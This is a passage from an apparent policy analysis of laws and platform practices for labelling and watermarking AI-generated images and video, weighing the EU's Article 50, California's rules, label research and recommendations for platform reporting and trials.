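| India's rules | Required where feasible | Required | Ask uploaders and check their answers |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Required of large AI companies | Optional for the user | Show provenance data from 2027 |
| New York's advertising law | None | Required for synthetic performers | None |

### What the duties miss

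Someone posting the Haifa video today could avoid most of the EU's rules. The company whose tool made the video would have to mark the file if it sold the tool in the EU. Whoever ran the Facebook page would have to label the post only if they were acting professionally, which the European Commission takes to include anyone who regularly earns money from the activity. Its examples of exempt use include deep fakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. Meta would have no duty under Article 50, because a platform that only distributes other people's media isn't a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect them, but it can't require this under Article 50.

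Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks to society, such as the effects of disinformation on elections. Its list of possible measures includes prominently marking deceptively realistic media, whether or not AI made the media. The law could therefore cover some fakes that Article 50 misses, although a platform may choose other measures.

Article 50 has gaps beyond the personal exemption. It binds whoever releases a complete AI system under an open-source licence, but not someone who releases only an open-source model for others to build on. Someone with moderate technical skill can run such a model at home without marking its output. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that it is unclear who would be liable if a person strips the marks from a commercial tool's output and spreads it.

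The law can still change how careless or self-interested people behave, and the creators who labelled only some of their TikTok posts may well respond to it. At present, people often do better by staying silent, because disclosing AI use lowers trust. In the earlier invented example, disclosure lowered trust by 20 points and exposure lowered it by 30, so disclosing was the better choice only if the chance of exposure was above two in three. A fine as bad as losing another 70 points would lower that threshold to one in five. Fines work only on people whom the authorities can identify and fine, and their effect depends on the chance of being caught, which hidden marks should raise.

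Even full compliance would tell viewers only about a picture's origin. Article 50 requires deployers to disclose that content is artificially generated or manipulated, but not which parts are real or whether the event happened. The makers of the Talarico ad could have met that part of the rule by printing the same two-word label in larger type.

The EU is stricter about visibility. According to the Commission, a disclosure isn't clear if people can easily overlook it, for example because it's under layers of menus. A label at the start of a video isn't enough if people are likely to join partway through. That should rule out the shrinking corner text in the Talarico ad, and a creator probably couldn't rely on a platform label that appears only in an expanded description.

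The Commission doesn't say how many labels are too many. The disclosure duty applies to each deep fake and each person who sees it, and the definition of a deep fake is wide enough to include ordinary-looking landscapes and some product pictures. A common icon will be easier to learn than dozens of company designs, but it will also look the same every time, and the students in the app-store experiment obeyed unchanging warnings less and less. The drafters of the Code wanted to "preferably test icons" before release, according to a March draft (European Commission, 2026). They also cited promising research on a second, clickable layer showing what had been manipulated. But the promised benefit was greater trustworthiness, and Gamage and colleagues found that people can trust a detailed label without noticing that AI was involved.

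### The case for disclosure

Small effects can add up. Meta's AI label loaded about 1.4 trillion times on Facebook and Instagram in 29 days of October 2024. To use two invented figures, if one load in 1,000 was on a misleading post and the label stopped one viewer in 200 from believing it, the label would have prevented about seven million false beliefs in a month, and no fact-checking organisation could reach that many people.

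Mistakes add up in the same way. If another ten loads in 1,000 were on accurate posts with AI pictures, and one viewer in 200 wrongly stopped believing those posts, viewers would lose 70 million true beliefs. Believing in a fake missile strike may do far more damage than doubting an article about wind farms, so labels could still do more good than harm. That depends on what share of labels land on deceptive posts and how bad each kind of error is, not just on the number of views.

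A second argument is that people have a right to know when they are looking at something synthetic, whatever they then decide to believe. This is the best reason for a plain AI label, because it holds even if labels have little effect on belief. Most participants who saw labels in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment wanted them on real platforms. But labels must be accurate to serve this right. A viewer who reads "AI-generated" on a lightly edited photograph and concludes that the scene never existed is worse informed than before. The Commission also claims that disclosure reduces deception, which this argument does not support.

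Investigators have more to gain from watermarks than viewers do. Suppose a fact-checker thinks a photograph is as likely to be AI-made as real, 60% of AI pictures carry a detectable watermark, and the detector wrongly flags one in 11,000 real pictures. Finding a watermark raises the chance that the picture is AI-made from 50% to more than 99.9%, while finding none lowers it only to about 29%. A fact-checker can act on a detected watermark and keep investigating if there is none, but a viewer scrolling past will probably do neither.

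Bontcheva and colleagues make detection results easier to use as evidence. Signatories must let people download the result for a particular file with a digital signature, a timestamp and a fingerprint of the file. A journalist could publish that record, and anyone could check that it refers to the same video. This is much better evidence than a screenshot of a website showing "AI detected".

Disclosure rules could also help protect genuine recordings from the liar's dividend. The signed metadata that identifies an AI picture can also record that a photograph came from a camera, so platforms that stop stripping it from AI pictures can preserve it for photographs too. The benefit will be small until most cameras and platforms take part, and some participants in Feng and colleagues' study doubted genuine pictures with incomplete records. The potential benefit is a reason to complete the system,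 but viewers should not be asked to rely on it yet.

### Marks that nobody sees

A hidden watermark can be useful even if viewers never learn of it. For example, Meta's platforms carried unlabelled copies of the Haifa video. If the original had carried a watermark that survived copying, Meta could have used software to find realistic, marked war footage and sent it to fact-checkers to judge the claim. If the watermark had also identified that particular video, Meta could have applied their verdict to every copy.

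Researchers and auditors with access to good detectors could also use marks to estimate how much AI media people see and what share of it has a label. The European Commission lists platforms, researchers and the media among those who should benefit from the marking duty, and it expects large platforms to use marks when they assess risks such as election disinformation.

Visible labels can make donors trust a charity less, teach people to ignore warnings, and make unlabelled fakes look more genuine. Invisible marks avoid these side effects because people don't see them. A platform could therefore read marks on every file and show labels on far fewer.

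Marks on AI-generated media are useful only if somebody reads them. AI companies already mark much of their output, but platforms have been poor at detecting and displaying the marks. The EU requires more marking but leaves detection by platforms largely voluntary, while California's duty for platforms is due to start in January. Based on the audit evidence, California is addressing the weaker step, which is detection and display.

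### Choices that fit the evidence better

**Wide coverage should come before stronger labels.** By the earlier calculation from the German experiment, labelling 30% of AI images lowers average belief in AI images by about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labelling 60% lowers it by 0.049. Doubling the label's strength at 30% coverage would lower it by 0.044 if the rise in belief in unlabelled images stayed the same, and by 0.031 if that rise doubled too. Doubling the strength would also be hard, since Wittenberg and colleagues' strongest December label was only about one and a half times as effective as the plain AI one.

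This is an inference from one experiment that tested a single level of coverage. The extra coverage must also reach deceptive posts.

**Deceptive items need stronger wording.** Survey experiments directly support this. Harm-based labels reduced people's willingness to share false posts more than a plain AI label did, though their advantage in reducing belief was small and uncertain. A law can't sensibly rely on the person who made the fake to add this wording, because a deceiver won't write "misleading" on their own post. Platforms and independent fact-checkers are better placed to add it after reviewing the claim. They should also say what really happened when they know, though this idea rests on laboratory studies of corrections and hasn't been tested on AI images.

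Lawmakers in the United States have less freedom here. *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that federal courts had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds by September 2026. Those laws regulated election media, not AI marking in general. A rule that requires a technical mark is likely to be easier to defend in an American court than one that makes officials decide which political messages are deceptive.

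**Platforms should publish their labelling coverage and error rates.** The share of AI-generated test files that received a visible label would be more useful than Meta's count of label views. Platforms should break that share down by AI tool and media type, and measure it again after the files have been downloaded and reposted. They should also report the share of real photographs they wrongly labelled. Indicator, a small newsroom, has already measured how many test files get labelled, so a large company can too.

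Nobody has tested whether publishing these figures would stop viewers from reading too much into a missing label, and most viewers would never see them. Regulators and researchers need them to tell whether a law is working, which is a stronger reason to publish them. The figures would also show whether a classifier was accurate enough to label posts without human review.

**Platforms should run randomised trials.** Suppose people reshare an AI-made post in 1% of views, and a better label would lower that to 0.95%. Detecting that change would take roughly 600,000 views in each of two groups. Academics can't recruit that many people, but Instagram's AI label loaded more than a million times every three seconds in October 2024.

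A platform that runs a trial of labels in the EU may be unable to include a control group with no label for deep fakes, because it shouldn't withhold a label that a deployer legally owes to every viewer. It could still compare two clear label designs, or test labels that it adds voluntarily, such as a line explaining what the picture doesn't prove. It could also survey a small sample of each group a day later to measure belief as well as sharing, and run the trial for several months to find out whether people stop responding.

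The EU's next review of the Code is due by mid-2028, and signatories are supposed to work on the icon in a dedicated task force. Before the review, the Commission could ask the platforms that signed the Code to test the icon against plain words, and publish the results whichever works better.
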